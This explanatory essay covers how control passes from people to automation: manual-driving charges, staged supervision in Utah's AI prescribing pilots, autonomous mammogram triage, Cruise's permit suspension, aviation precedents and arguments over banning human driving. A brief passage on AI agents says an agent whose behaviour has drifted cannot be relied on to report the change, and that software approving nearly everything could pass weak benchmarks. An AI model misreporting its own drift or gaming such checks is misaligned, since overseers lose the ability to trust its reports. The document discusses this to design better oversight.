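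The same calculation produces very different charges in different cities. In Phoenix, where people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.56, insurance would already cover the external harm, so the charge would be zero. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 for human drivers produces a charge of 35 cents a mile. With the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's uncorrected figure of 1.27 instead, the charge there would be zero even if robotaxis never hurt anybody. A city would struggle to defend a tax that could be 35 cents a mile or zero depending on which of two reasonable benchmarks it used.

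These figures come from city streets and don't apply to all roads. A rural road has fewer cars to hit, but crashes at higher speeds are more often fatal. More basically, a farmer in Montana can't replace a manual mile with a robotaxi mile, so the gap measures a benefit that isn't available there.

### What governments and businesses charge for now

No country or American state appears to tax human driving as such. But charges for doing other things by hand are common, and most recover the cost of handling. From August 2023, crossing one of New York's major toll bridges cost $6.94 with an electronic tag and $11.19 when billed by post. From May 2024, Britain's company registry charged £34 for an annual statement filed online and £62 for one on paper. The American broker Charles Schwab adds $25 when a customer places a share order through staff.

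These charges can move most people to the automated method quickly, because it is cheap and nearly everyone can use it. But they are weak precedents for taxing motorists, because the fee on a paper form pays for a clerk to open it, while the manual-mile charge would pay for injuries to strangers.

Aviation and share trading offer no closer match. European rules let countries adjust their air navigation charges to encourage airlines to fit new equipment, but airlines would pay more for lacking the equipment, not for using a human pilot. On stock exchanges, manual orders don't always cost more than electronic ones. NYSE Arca's options market has charged some firms less for manual trades.

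Governments have been more willing to tax automated operation than manual operation. France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 introduced taxes on high-frequency traders who cancel or change too many of their orders. Italy charges 0.02 per cent of the value of orders changed or cancelled within half a second, once those orders exceed a set share of the total. France's tax exempted market-making, a large part of what such firms do, and raised almost nothing. Both taxes target behaviour that regulators thought harmful, and a firm can avoid them by cancelling fewer orders while its algorithms keep trading.

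Taxes on robotaxis mostly treat them like other taxis. San Francisco takes 3.25 per cent of the fare for a solo ride, whether a person or a computer drives, and Nevada takes 3 per cent from both kinds of service. Tennessee's legislature, however, created a separate per-mile tax on autonomous vehicles in 2016. If a robotaxi causes less harm per mile than the car it replaces, a tax on robotaxis alone discourages the safer choice, unless it accounts for some other harm, such as congestion from empty cars.

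In medicine, Froomkin and colleagues considered taxing diagnostic software to keep doctors involved. They treat the feared loss of expertise as an external cost, because it would fall on the whole profession, not just on the hospital that saves the money. The government could tax the software, subsidise the employment of doctors, or use the tax to pay for the subsidy.

They see serious problems with both the tax and the subsidy. There is no agreed definition of the software to be taxed, an objection critics also raised against the "robot tax" that the European Parliament rejected in 2017. A tax would raise the price of care, and if it worked by discouraging hospitals from using the software, patients would lose the more accurate diagnosis. A subsidy from general taxation would hurt patients less directly. Both tools are also too blunt for their aim, which is to have hospitals use good software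 in a way that leaves doctors something meaningful to do.

Froomkin and colleagues are more interested in a smaller tax on the software that would pay for a reserve corps of expert radiologists, who would check the software's accuracy, produce new training data, do research and respond to emergencies. Setting this tax requires only a budget for the corps, with no need to estimate the harm done by each scan. To use invented figures, if the corps cost $200 million a year and American hospitals ran 100 million scans through the software, the tax would be $2 a scan. They admit that no market would determine how large the corps should be. Still, this is the best-designed of these charges because the money goes directly to the human expertise that automation puts at risk.

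### People with no alternative

A charge on manual miles works by making people switch, so it is hardest to justify where they can't. Someone in a city with robotaxis could avoid the $1,530 by changing how they travel. A home-care worker who drives 18,000 miles a year between villages would pay about $2,300 and have no alternative. The tax would take a larger share of a low income than of a high one, and a rich enthusiast could pay it and keep driving by hand.

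Returning the money in equal shares helps at first. If everyone still drove manually, averaging 12,000 miles and receiving $1,530 back, the average motorist would break even and the care worker would lose about $770. But the refund shrinks as other people switch to automated driving, so the last manual drivers would lose the most when they were least able to switch. Once half of all miles are automated, the refund falls to about $770 and the care worker's loss doubles.

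A fairer design would charge only for trips that an approved automated service could have made at a similar price. Lemonade's connection to Tesla's computers shows that a car can record whether a person or the software drove each mile, but the government would also need to know where each trip began and ended, and many people would resist sharing that. A simpler rule could apply the charge only within cities where automated services are widespread, and exempt disabled people whose adapted cars have no automated equivalent. The charge would then cover fewer miles, but they would be in places where the injury figures were collected and drivers had a choice.

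## How is control handed over in stages, and what takes it back?

Charging people for working by hand is fair only where a machine is already approved to do the work. Regulators usually grant that approval in stages and keep the power to reverse it if the results are bad.

### The usual sequence

A full version of the process has six steps, beginning with a silent trial in which the machine works on real cases but nobody acts on its output.

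| Step | What people still do | Evidence needed to begin it | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Everything | Good results on old cases | The hospital or company that runs the trial |
| Advice | Decide, after seeing the machine's output | The output compares well with experts' answers and with what later happened | The product's regulator and the employer |
| Human approval | Approve each decision before it takes effect | People do at least as well with the advice as without it | The regulator and a professional who accepts responsibility |
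| Audited samples | Check some decisions afterwards | Reviewers seldom change a decision, and their changes no longer improve results | The regulator and the professional licensing body |
| Independent action in a narrow operating domain | Handle everything outside the domain and watch overall results | Little harm in the audited cases, and a tested way to return work to people | The regulator and whoever runs the service |
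| Widening | Handle fewer cases | New results from the new places, patients or conditions | The same bodies, deciding again |

Real programmes merge or skip steps. Each step is also hard to judge, because the evidence comes from the arrangement that the step would end. For example, while a doctor approves every prescription, a low rate of harm could mean that the software is good or that the doctor caught its mistakes. How often the doctor had to correct the software is a more useful measure.

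### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments under such an agreement. The starting price is $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

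Patients upload photographs of their face in different lighting and answer questions about their health. The software chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients check in weekly, and that those not improving go to a clinician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician supervision is reduced in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The software then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterward, every day. Once that phase has covered 500 patients, physicians check only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

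By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error would show that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, and 500 would show that it is below about 0.6 per cent. (Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the daily reviews cover roughly the *next* 500 patients. In that case the total is 600 and the limit is 0.5 per cent.)

Those limits assume that the reviewing physician notices every error. If the physician notices only 30 per cent of them, the error rate could be as high as 10 per cent after 100 patients with no errors found, and as high as 2 per cent after 500.

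A perfect record might also mean that the physician had stopped looking closely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with close to 4 per cent, the chance of 100 patients in a row without a disagreement is below 2 per cent. Four disagreements in 100 would be more believable, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 9 per cent. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams.

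Rare harms could easily go undetected in both phases. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not occurring among 500 patients. Because the reported design has no comparison group, it also cannot show that the software outperforms doctors. That gap may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm and a patient's alternative may be a long wait or no treatment, but it would be a poor precedent for drugs that can kill.

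### Refills, and the trouble with totals

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers a simpler decision. The software can renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, but cannot start or change a treatment. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they do. Physicians then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

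Samples of that size detect common faults slowly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 10 wrong. A 5 per cent review has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one error, and a 10 per cent review has about a 65 per cent chance. The physician reviewing the sample must still recognise the error.

The state has since tightened the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, the software could have left close supervision for a drug it had hardly ever renewed. If the 250 prescriptions had been spread evenly over ten groups, a record with no errors would have ruled out an overall error rate above about 1.2 per cent, but for any one group it would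 have ruled out only a rate above about 11 per cent.

The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list. Butalbital is a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Removing them returned part of the work to doctors without ending the pilot.

Control can return to people in individual cases too. The software must hand over a case if the patient's condition seems to be getting worse or the records conflict. Patients can ask for a human at any time, and pharmacists can send a renewal to a physician. If the company breaches its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void. Either side can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

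Some responsibility never moves to the machine. Every prescription in these pilots goes out under a named physician's licence, even when no physician has read it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. That gives an injured patient someone to sue, but a physician whose name is on thousands of unread prescriptions could become another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

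### Mammograms that nobody reads

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97 per cent are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The certification covers only organised screening and scans the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads the rest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

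A notified body, an organisation that European governments authorise to assess medical devices, approved Vara's AI to clear mammograms alone. Vara has not named the body, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The largest published study behind the product is PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used the AI and 5.7 when they did not, and slightly fewer women had to return for more tests. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI as an aid to two radiologists, not as a replacement for them. MASAI has the same limitation, since a radiologist read every scan there too.

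Vara also relies on seven years of monitoring every case its software has handled. This could be stronger evidence for this use than PRAIM's main result, because as long as radiologists read every scan, the company can count how often they found cancer in one its software would have cleared. The records are in effect a long silent trial, and an independent analysis of them would help any programme considering the product.

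The software scores each scan for suspicion and clears those below a cut-off (the "operating point"). A higher cut-off saves more work but misses more cancers. The same cut-off may also have different effects at different sites, because a new type of scanner or an older group of patients can shift the scores. Vara's ATMON system therefore sets and monitors the cut-off at each site.

ATMON also tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, how often women return for tests, and how often they turn out to have cancer. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading everything. Vara's announcement gives no figures for the limits. Limits that are too tight would often return work to radiologists unnecessarily, while limits that are too loose could let a fault continue for months.

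Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. The EU has postponed that requirement for medical devices until 2 August 2028, The Next Web reports. Monitoring a whole site may well satisfy Article 14, but it is a different safeguard from a radiologist looking at the scan.

### How would anyone find a missed cancer?

Once radiologists stop reading the scans that the software clears, they lose the most direct way to discover its mistakes. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study in which researchers ran a commercial AI system on 30,724 past examinations. The researchers estimated that sorting scans by risk could reduce human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The study used three-dimensional scans, and Vara's miss rate may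 differ.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer that radiologists would have found, and the software clears 7,000 scans. If the software misses 2.7 per cent of those cancers, the cleared scans contain about 1.6 of them, or one per 4,300 cleared scans. If radiologists re-read a random 5 per cent of the cleared scans, they would find a missed cancer about once for every 120,000 women screened. A random audit would therefore take years to reveal much at a single site.

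The site's cancer detection rate is also slow to reveal a fault. A site that screens 1,000 women a month would find about six cancers. If a fault made the software miss 27 per cent of them, the site would find between four and five a month on average. But a site with no fault finds four or fewer in more than a quarter of months by chance.

Other warning signs can appear sooner. If a new scanner raised the share of scans cleared from 70 to 80 per cent, a site of this size would probably notice within a week, long before it could count any missed cancers. A sudden change like that is a good reason to return the scans to radiologists while somebody investigates, even though it doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed.

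Many of the missed cancers would eventually be found, either when the woman noticed a lump or at her next screening. Linking screening records to cancer registries would let a programme re-examine the scan the software had cleared. That information arrives months or years late, so it can protect future patients but not those whose cancers the software missed. It is also hard to interpret at small sites. Ordinary double reading in MASAI was followed by about 18 cancers per 10,000 women between screenings, so one or two more would not stand out.

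A better audit would concentrate on scans just below the cut-off, where missed cancers are probably most common. A programme could also keep one woman in ten, chosen at random, on full double reading. This would reduce the savings but provide a permanent comparison group.

The women would not necessarily be worse off overall. PRAIM found 10 more cancers per 10,000 women with AI, compared with 1.6 missed in the example. If most of that gain remained when radiologists stopped reading the clearest scans, screening would still find more cancers than it does now, but PRAIM's results don't show whether it would remain.

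Going back to full reading also requires enough radiologists. A site with 1,000 scans a month needs 2,000 readings if two people read each scan, but only 600 if the software clears 700 of them. A programme that had reduced its staff to match would need an extra 1,400 readings a month. Unless it had arranged for these in advance, the automatic return to human reading would probably create a backlog.

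Certification permits the sale of the software, but national screening guidelines determine whether a programme may use it this way. Some guidelines currently bar this use, and no programme has to adopt it. Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately.

### How Cruise lost its permits

California's regulation of driverless cars shows what can happen when a regulator has to take control back. In 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To move to the next permit, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars for the conditions in which they would drive. The California Public Utilities Commission decided whether the cars could carry paying passengers.

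On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, but let the company keep testing with safety drivers. The DMV set no end date for the suspension.

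The DMV judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said at the time that it had shown them the whole video, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The suspension followed from a single crash rather than Cruise's average crash rate. The crash showed that the software, which ran on every car in the fleet, could make a terrible decision after a collision. The three-week delay also shows the danger of relying on the company for the facts. A regulator that automatically received the full recording of any serious crash could have acted sooner and relied less on Cruise.

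### Two engines over the ocean

Aviation has a more encouraging precedent, although it concerns a spare engine rather than a human operator. From 1953, American rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. The piston engines of the day failed often enough to make longer crossings risky. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and allowed longer distances for some aircraft in 2007.

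Each extension required more reliable engines. For 120 minutes, the world fleet of that aircraft and engine had to average no more than about one engine shutdown per 20,000 engine hours. For 180 minutes, the limit was one per 50,000. The airline also needed experience, normally a year of 120-minute routes before it could fly 180-minute ones.

Suppose one engine stops at the furthest point from an airport. At the highest engine failure rate allowed for 120-minute diversions, the chance that the other engine also stops before the plane reaches the airport is 2 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000. At the rate allowed for 180-minute diversions, it is 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. The stricter requirement more than offset the longer diversion.

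This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. In 2018 the FAA learned that some Rolls-Royce engines on Boeing 787s had compressor blades that could crack, and that if one engine stopped, the extra load on the other might make it fail too. It cut the limit for those aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines could keep flying them, but only on routes closer to airports. The FAA already had a smaller operating domain to fall back on, so it did not have to choose between grounding the aircraft and leaving them alone.

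The aviation precedent works because engine shutdowns are common enough to count and closely connected to the accident regulators fear. A physician's disagreement with an acne prescription is also easy to count, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of serious harm. A medical regulator would need to find a similarly informative warning event before copying the aviation model.

### Earning autonomy, and losing it

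Researchers and companies now apply much the same idea to AI agents. In this view, people should relax their checks on an agent only as it builds a record of working reliably under supervision. The amount of checking should also depend on the task. A good record of drafting emails is not enough reason to let an agent delete a database unchecked, because a bad email is usually easier to fix than a wrongly deleted database.

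An agent's track record can go out of date more quickly than an engine's. The agent may store information from earlier tasks and encounter new websites or tools, so its behaviour can change even when its developer has not updated the software. The monitoring has to be independent of the agent, because an agent whose behaviour has drifted cannot be relied on to report the change.

The word "earned" can also make a weak test sound rigorous, especially when the company helps to write the test. The benchmarks in Doctronic's proposal include the share of eligible requests the software approves, its speed and customer satisfaction. Software that approved nearly everything would do well on all three. The list also includes agreement with physicians, which is more useful, but it sets no pass mark. Utah's AI office says that it and the licensing agency must approve any benchmarks a company proposes,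 and that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate.

The office also says it checks the key figures itself and will have outside evaluators examine new proposals. These are real safeguards, but the reviewing physicians may still have ties to the company. Fadul is both Nolla's chief medical adviser and one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the state supervises the prescribing pilots. The state could address part of the problem by choosing the sample itself and sending it to outside doctors, who would decide on a treatment before seeing the software's choice.

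Software updates complicate patient counts as they do Waymo's mileage, since the first 500 patients may have used a different version from the 501st. Running the new version on old cases first is a reasonable compromise between restarting the count and ignoring the update. If the new version changes 100 decisions out of 10,000, doctors can review those 100 before anyone relies on the update. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for a plan of specified changes, including how they will test them. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

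Perhaps the easiest mistake is to end a stage just because enough patients have passed through it. Utah's office says its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance. Doctronic needs the office's approval to leave the first phase. But a busy official who sees 250 completed prescriptions and no complaints may approve the next step without asking how many errors the reviewers could have caught.

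The expiry date works in the opposite direction, because the ordinary rule returns if Utah does nothing. The state's agreements last 12 months at first and can be extended at most twice, for 12 months each time. A company that wants to continue has to persuade officials to act. This default is sensible while the evidence is limited, but it could become harmful if the software proved better than the doctors and patients lost access to it because someone missed a deadline.

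## Who may decide to end human control?

Someone has to approve each stage of a handover, and who approves it can matter as much as the evidence. For more than a decade, some American airlines flew the Boeing 737 with two people in the cockpit and others with three, because each had negotiated its own crew size. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a public inquiry into crew size for the next generation of airliners.

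### A third seat in the cockpit

From 1948, new American airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off had to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. In 1965 the FAA began setting the minimum crew by workload instead of weight. The DC-9 and the 737 then entered service approved for two pilots and no engineer. When the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected and threatened to shut down the country's airlines. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the union called off a walkout planned for 2 March 1981 in return for a presidential task force.

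A U.S. presidential task force had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming Boeing 757 and 767. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA test pilot and the Air Force's inspector general. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes their ten days of public hearings, visits to manufacturers and dozens of flights in the cockpit.

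ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member eased the pilots' workload at busy times, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots' groups replied that automation had reduced the workload, and that a third crew member with little to do could become bored and distract the others. Pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

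The task force compiled its own list of 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member's conduct as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

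Turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s explained most of the gap in the first row. The other rows differ on which crew size had the lower rate. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures, because most accidents happen near airports and hours of quiet cruising make long-haul aircraft look safer. That is sensible, but the rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-member crews and 51 with three. Allowing for chance, the two-member rate per departure could have been anywhere from half the three-member rate to nearly 40 per cent higher.

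Some evidence favoured having a third crew member. In near-collisions reported by three-member crews who saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member saw it first in 37 per cent of cases, compared with about a third expected if all three were equally watchful. But nobody knows how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later, and the reports were voluntary and unverified, so the task force gave them little weight.

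The three members unanimously concluded that two-member crews were safe and that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They described the safety records of two- and three-member crews as statistically indistinguishable, but the accident figures do not prove their judgment that two-member crews were "at least as safe".

When the evidence is inconclusive, the result depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. In 1981 the third crew member had no proven benefit, which counted against keeping one. When EASA considered letting one pilot fly alone in cruise, it kept the second pilot partly because nobody had shown that flying with one was equally safe. The difference is defensible, since two-member crews had already made 19 million departures by 1981 and no airline has comparable experience with a single pilot. But whoever sets up an inquiry should say in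 advance which side has to prove what.

The union's own history, *Flying the Line*, calls the outcome "a foregone conclusion". It describes the threatened shutdown as a ploy by ALPA's president, J.J. O'Donnell, who had quietly worked for Reagan's campaign and expected an inquiry in return. Tom Ashwood, then the union's secretary, called the inquiry a "set-up" between O'Donnell and the transport secretary. Ashwood was on the losing side, and outsiders can check the panel's reasoning against the published figures. But the figures were ambiguous enough that a biased panel could still have reached the answer it wanted.

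According to Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck*, the two-person cockpit then became the standard. The finding set a minimum crew, but airlines could still use a larger one. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reports that the Australian airline Ansett ordered its 767s with a third seat, and TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767* says the planes flew with three crew until 1998.

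### When the airline decides

Before 1981, American airlines and their pilots mostly settled crew size in private. In 1964 a committee of Delta pilots inspected the new DC-9 and recommended two pilots, and Delta wrote that into the pilots' contract. After a year of flying the plane, only two of 75 pilots thought it needed three. United had to fly its 737s with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

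Arbitrators sometimes matched the size of the crew to the conditions in which an airline flew. In 1971, one allowed Aloha Airlines to fly 737s with two pilots because it operated in light traffic and fair weather, but endorsed three for other U.S. airlines. Two years later, another required three at Wien Air Alaska, where conditions were harsher.

But power also affected the result. When Wien decided to drop the third crew member in 1977, its pilots went on strike for about 22 months, until a board appointed by President Jimmy Carter persuaded both sides to accept a crew of two. *Flying the Line* says crew size was only part of that dispute. It also quotes O'Donnell's closest aide as saying the union could hold out at big airlines but not at small ones, where managers could replace strikers. The size of an airline's workforce has no bearing on whether its aircraft need a third crew member.

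Passengers took no part in these negotiations, and they have no say when an insurer demands a second pilot for a business jet. Small investors did not choose whether the New York Stock Exchange should replace its specialists. Private decisions have some advantages, since a company can try an arrangement, compare it with its rivals' and change its mind. They are easiest to accept when the people at risk know about the change and can go elsewhere, but pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars.

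### Should the law forbid people to drive?

The risk to pedestrians is central to the best-known argument for banning manual driving. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University (2018), set it out in *When human beings are like drunk robots*:

1. People may be entitled to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it.
2. The public tolerates the danger from ordinary driving because people need to travel. It resents danger that travel does not require, which is why laws against drink-driving have strong support.
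3. Once a car can make the journey by itself with less risk to others, the extra risk from a human driver is unnecessary.
4. At that point, driving by hand should be illegal, as drink-driving is.

The argument applies only to cars that need no human supervision. Sparrow and Howard expect supervised systems to be dangerous, because an inattentive person may need more than 30 seconds to understand the situation when the car asks for help. They also think it would be wrong to sell driverless cars before they are safer than human drivers.

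Crash data give the comparison with drunk driving some support. NHTSA researchers have estimated that a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. That figure includes injuries to people inside the car, so it does not directly measure the risk to others. But if the risk to others differs by roughly as much, a society that punishes drunk drivers needs a reason to treat sober ones differently.

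A ban on manual driving would restrict people more than the ban on drunk driving does. Somebody who has been drinking can take a taxi home and drive the next day, whereas a ban on manual driving would apply to every journey from then on. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that the law already allows some avoidable danger. Lower speed limits would save lives, but most countries do not set them as low as they could. Lawmakers therefore weigh the risk against what people would have to give up, and the case for a ban depends on driverless cars being a good substitute at a similar price.

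A ban should also be compared with milder measures. If automatic braking, speed limiters and alcohol locks halved human drivers' injury crashes, from 3.77 to about 1.9 per million miles, replacing those drivers with cars as safe as Waymo's would prevent about 1.2 crashes per million miles instead of 3.1. The milder measures would therefore provide most of the benefit without a ban on human driving.

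The philosophers Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll also defend an eventual ban, but would set aside places where enthusiasts could still drive. This is a good answer to people who enjoy driving, but it doesn't help people with no driverless service, for whom a ban on driving is close to a ban on travel. Driverless cars would also give new freedom to people whose disabilities prevent them from driving, but that benefit doesn't require banning everyone else from driving.

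It is harder to use exemptions to protect privacy or prevent dependence on a few companies. A robotaxi company knows where each passenger got in and out, and after a ban on human driving, anyone without an automated car of their own would have to let a company record this whenever they travelled by car. If only two or three companies ran the cars, they could raise fares or refuse a customer, and a fault could stop a whole city's transport. Parliament or Congress could limit how long companies keep travel records and require them to carry everybody on equal terms, but it would need to do so before a ban, while people could still refuse the service.

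Sparrow and Howard's argument survives these objections in some places. A ban on manual driving, like a charge on manual miles, would be fairest in a city that has plentiful automated services and exempts drivers who have no substitute. Even there, the decision belongs to a legislature or an elected council, because it takes a freedom from people who have not agreed to give it up. A carmaker may stop selling cars with steering wheels, but it has no authority to ban other people from driving theirs.

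### A duty to use the better machine

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes beyond driving and proposes a right to demand AI when it outperforms people, and a duty on institutions to deploy it. In some circumstances, she would prohibit human intervention altogether. Lobel thinks lawmakers judge AI against perfection and overlook the failures of the people it would replace. She blames this partly on people's preference for the status quo, distrust of anything artificial and overconfidence in their own abilities.

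Lobel asks policymakers to make at least six comparisons. Applied to software that reads mammograms, they might look like this:

| What to compare | Question about mammograms |
|---|---|
| Performance | Does the software or the radiologist miss fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms? |
| Scale and access | Could the software serve towns that have no radiologist? |
| Opacity | How well can each explain a particular reading? |
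| Tracing failures | Whose mistakes are easier to detect and follow back to a cause? |
| Learning | Which is likely to improve more in the next few years? |
| Liability | Which arrangement makes it easier for an injured patient to be compensated? |

Lobel's list is a good guard against holding machines to a stricter standard than radiologists. A radiologist's explanation may be made up after the fact, and hospitals rarely keep a complete record of each radiologist's errors. But a machine could do better on four of the comparisons and worse on two, and Lobel gives no rule for weighing them. A hospital in a city with many radiologists might care most about tracing failures, while a remote clinic might care most about access, so somebody with authority over each still has to decide which comparisons matter most there.

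Some of Lobel's evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She cites a federal figure that attributes 94 per cent of serious crashes to human error. That figure records the last failure before the crash, so it does not mean that a machine would have avoided 94 per cent of them. She also says that laws requiring automation hardly exist, but her own example is a requirement that aircraft flying 1,000 feet apart use autopilot.

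Lobel's proposed right to demand AI would give patients an extra option, while a duty to deploy it would take a choice away from hospitals, and a ban on human intervention would take one away from patients too. She reports experiments in which patients would accept worse care to have a human decide, and treats this preference as irrational. But an adult who chooses a human radiologist mostly risks their own health. By Sparrow and Howard's reasoning, that person has a stronger claim to refuse the machine than a motorist does, although a public health service need not pay any extra cost.

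Lobel treats a machine's safety and what happens to the people it replaces as separate questions, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed California's truck bill in 2023. But separating them makes it easier to answer the first and postpone the second indefinitely. In 1981, the task force was asked only about safety, so its report had no plan for flight engineers.

### A right to a human decision

If people can have a right to a machine's decision, perhaps they should also have a right to a human one, which Article 22 of the GDPR partly provides. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people are entitled to take part and hear reasons, that the state owes each person individual judgement, and that machine decisions harm the wider society. Huq concluded that none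 of them supports a general right.

So Huq opposes Lobel less than the title suggests. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a right to a human one. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 defendants it rates at 20 per cent go on to miss their hearing. People could use this right to challenge a bad system in court, but it would not require anyone to replace a human with a good system.

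However, calibration only means that a score is accurate on average across a group. That does little to help a defendant who wants to explain why last year's missed hearing was the hospital's fault. A right to be heard on appeal would help more, and it would not require a person to make every first decision.

The philosopher John Danaher raises a different objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in them and understand them well enough to object. A system may produce better results and still fail this test, as would a council of experts that governed without explaining its decisions. Danaher doubts that people can either limit the spread of such systems or adapt to them well enough to keep meaningful control.

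Danaher's worry is most convincing when a system decides what people owe or may do. Citizens don't need to follow every calculation an emergency brake makes, because they can understand the rule it must meet and see whether cars hit things. They can't judge a benefits system in the same way if nobody can say which facts led it to reject a claim. Lobel's view that people should have no general right to know when AI has made a decision looks weakest here, because claimants won't think to challenge the software if they don't know it rejected them.

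### What makes the decision legitimate?

A government can learn from opinion polls that the public will resist a change, but not whether the change is justified. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* reports that 80 per cent of people polled want two pilots working together. The union is campaigning to keep two pilots, and people may answer differently if the second pilot makes tickets more expensive. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from this year in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and a November survey by USC Annenberg that found broad support for more oversight of AI. Neither result shows whether people would accept a machine in a particular job once it had a better record than humans.

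A legitimate process should first publish its evidence, including results that favour the other side. McLucas and colleagues did this well by reporting the accident rate per flight hour that a critic would quote. In a private negotiation, neither side has to publish anything.

The decision should also be the responsibility of someone who can lose office or be taken to court over it. In 1981 the FAA had approved the aircraft and a panel chosen by the president had reviewed it, so voters knew whom to blame. It is harder to tell who is responsible when a company designs the test, an outside body certifies the product and a hospital decides to use it. One of them should have to sign a statement explaining why the machine is ready to work without a person.

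The people who bear the consequences of a decision should be heard before it is made. The task force heard mostly from airlines, manufacturers and crew associations. Passengers could send letters, but no passenger organisation appears on its list of witnesses. Similarly, an inquiry into robotaxis would hear from Waymo and the Teamsters without prompting, but it would have to seek out cyclists, disabled passengers and professional drivers who have no union.

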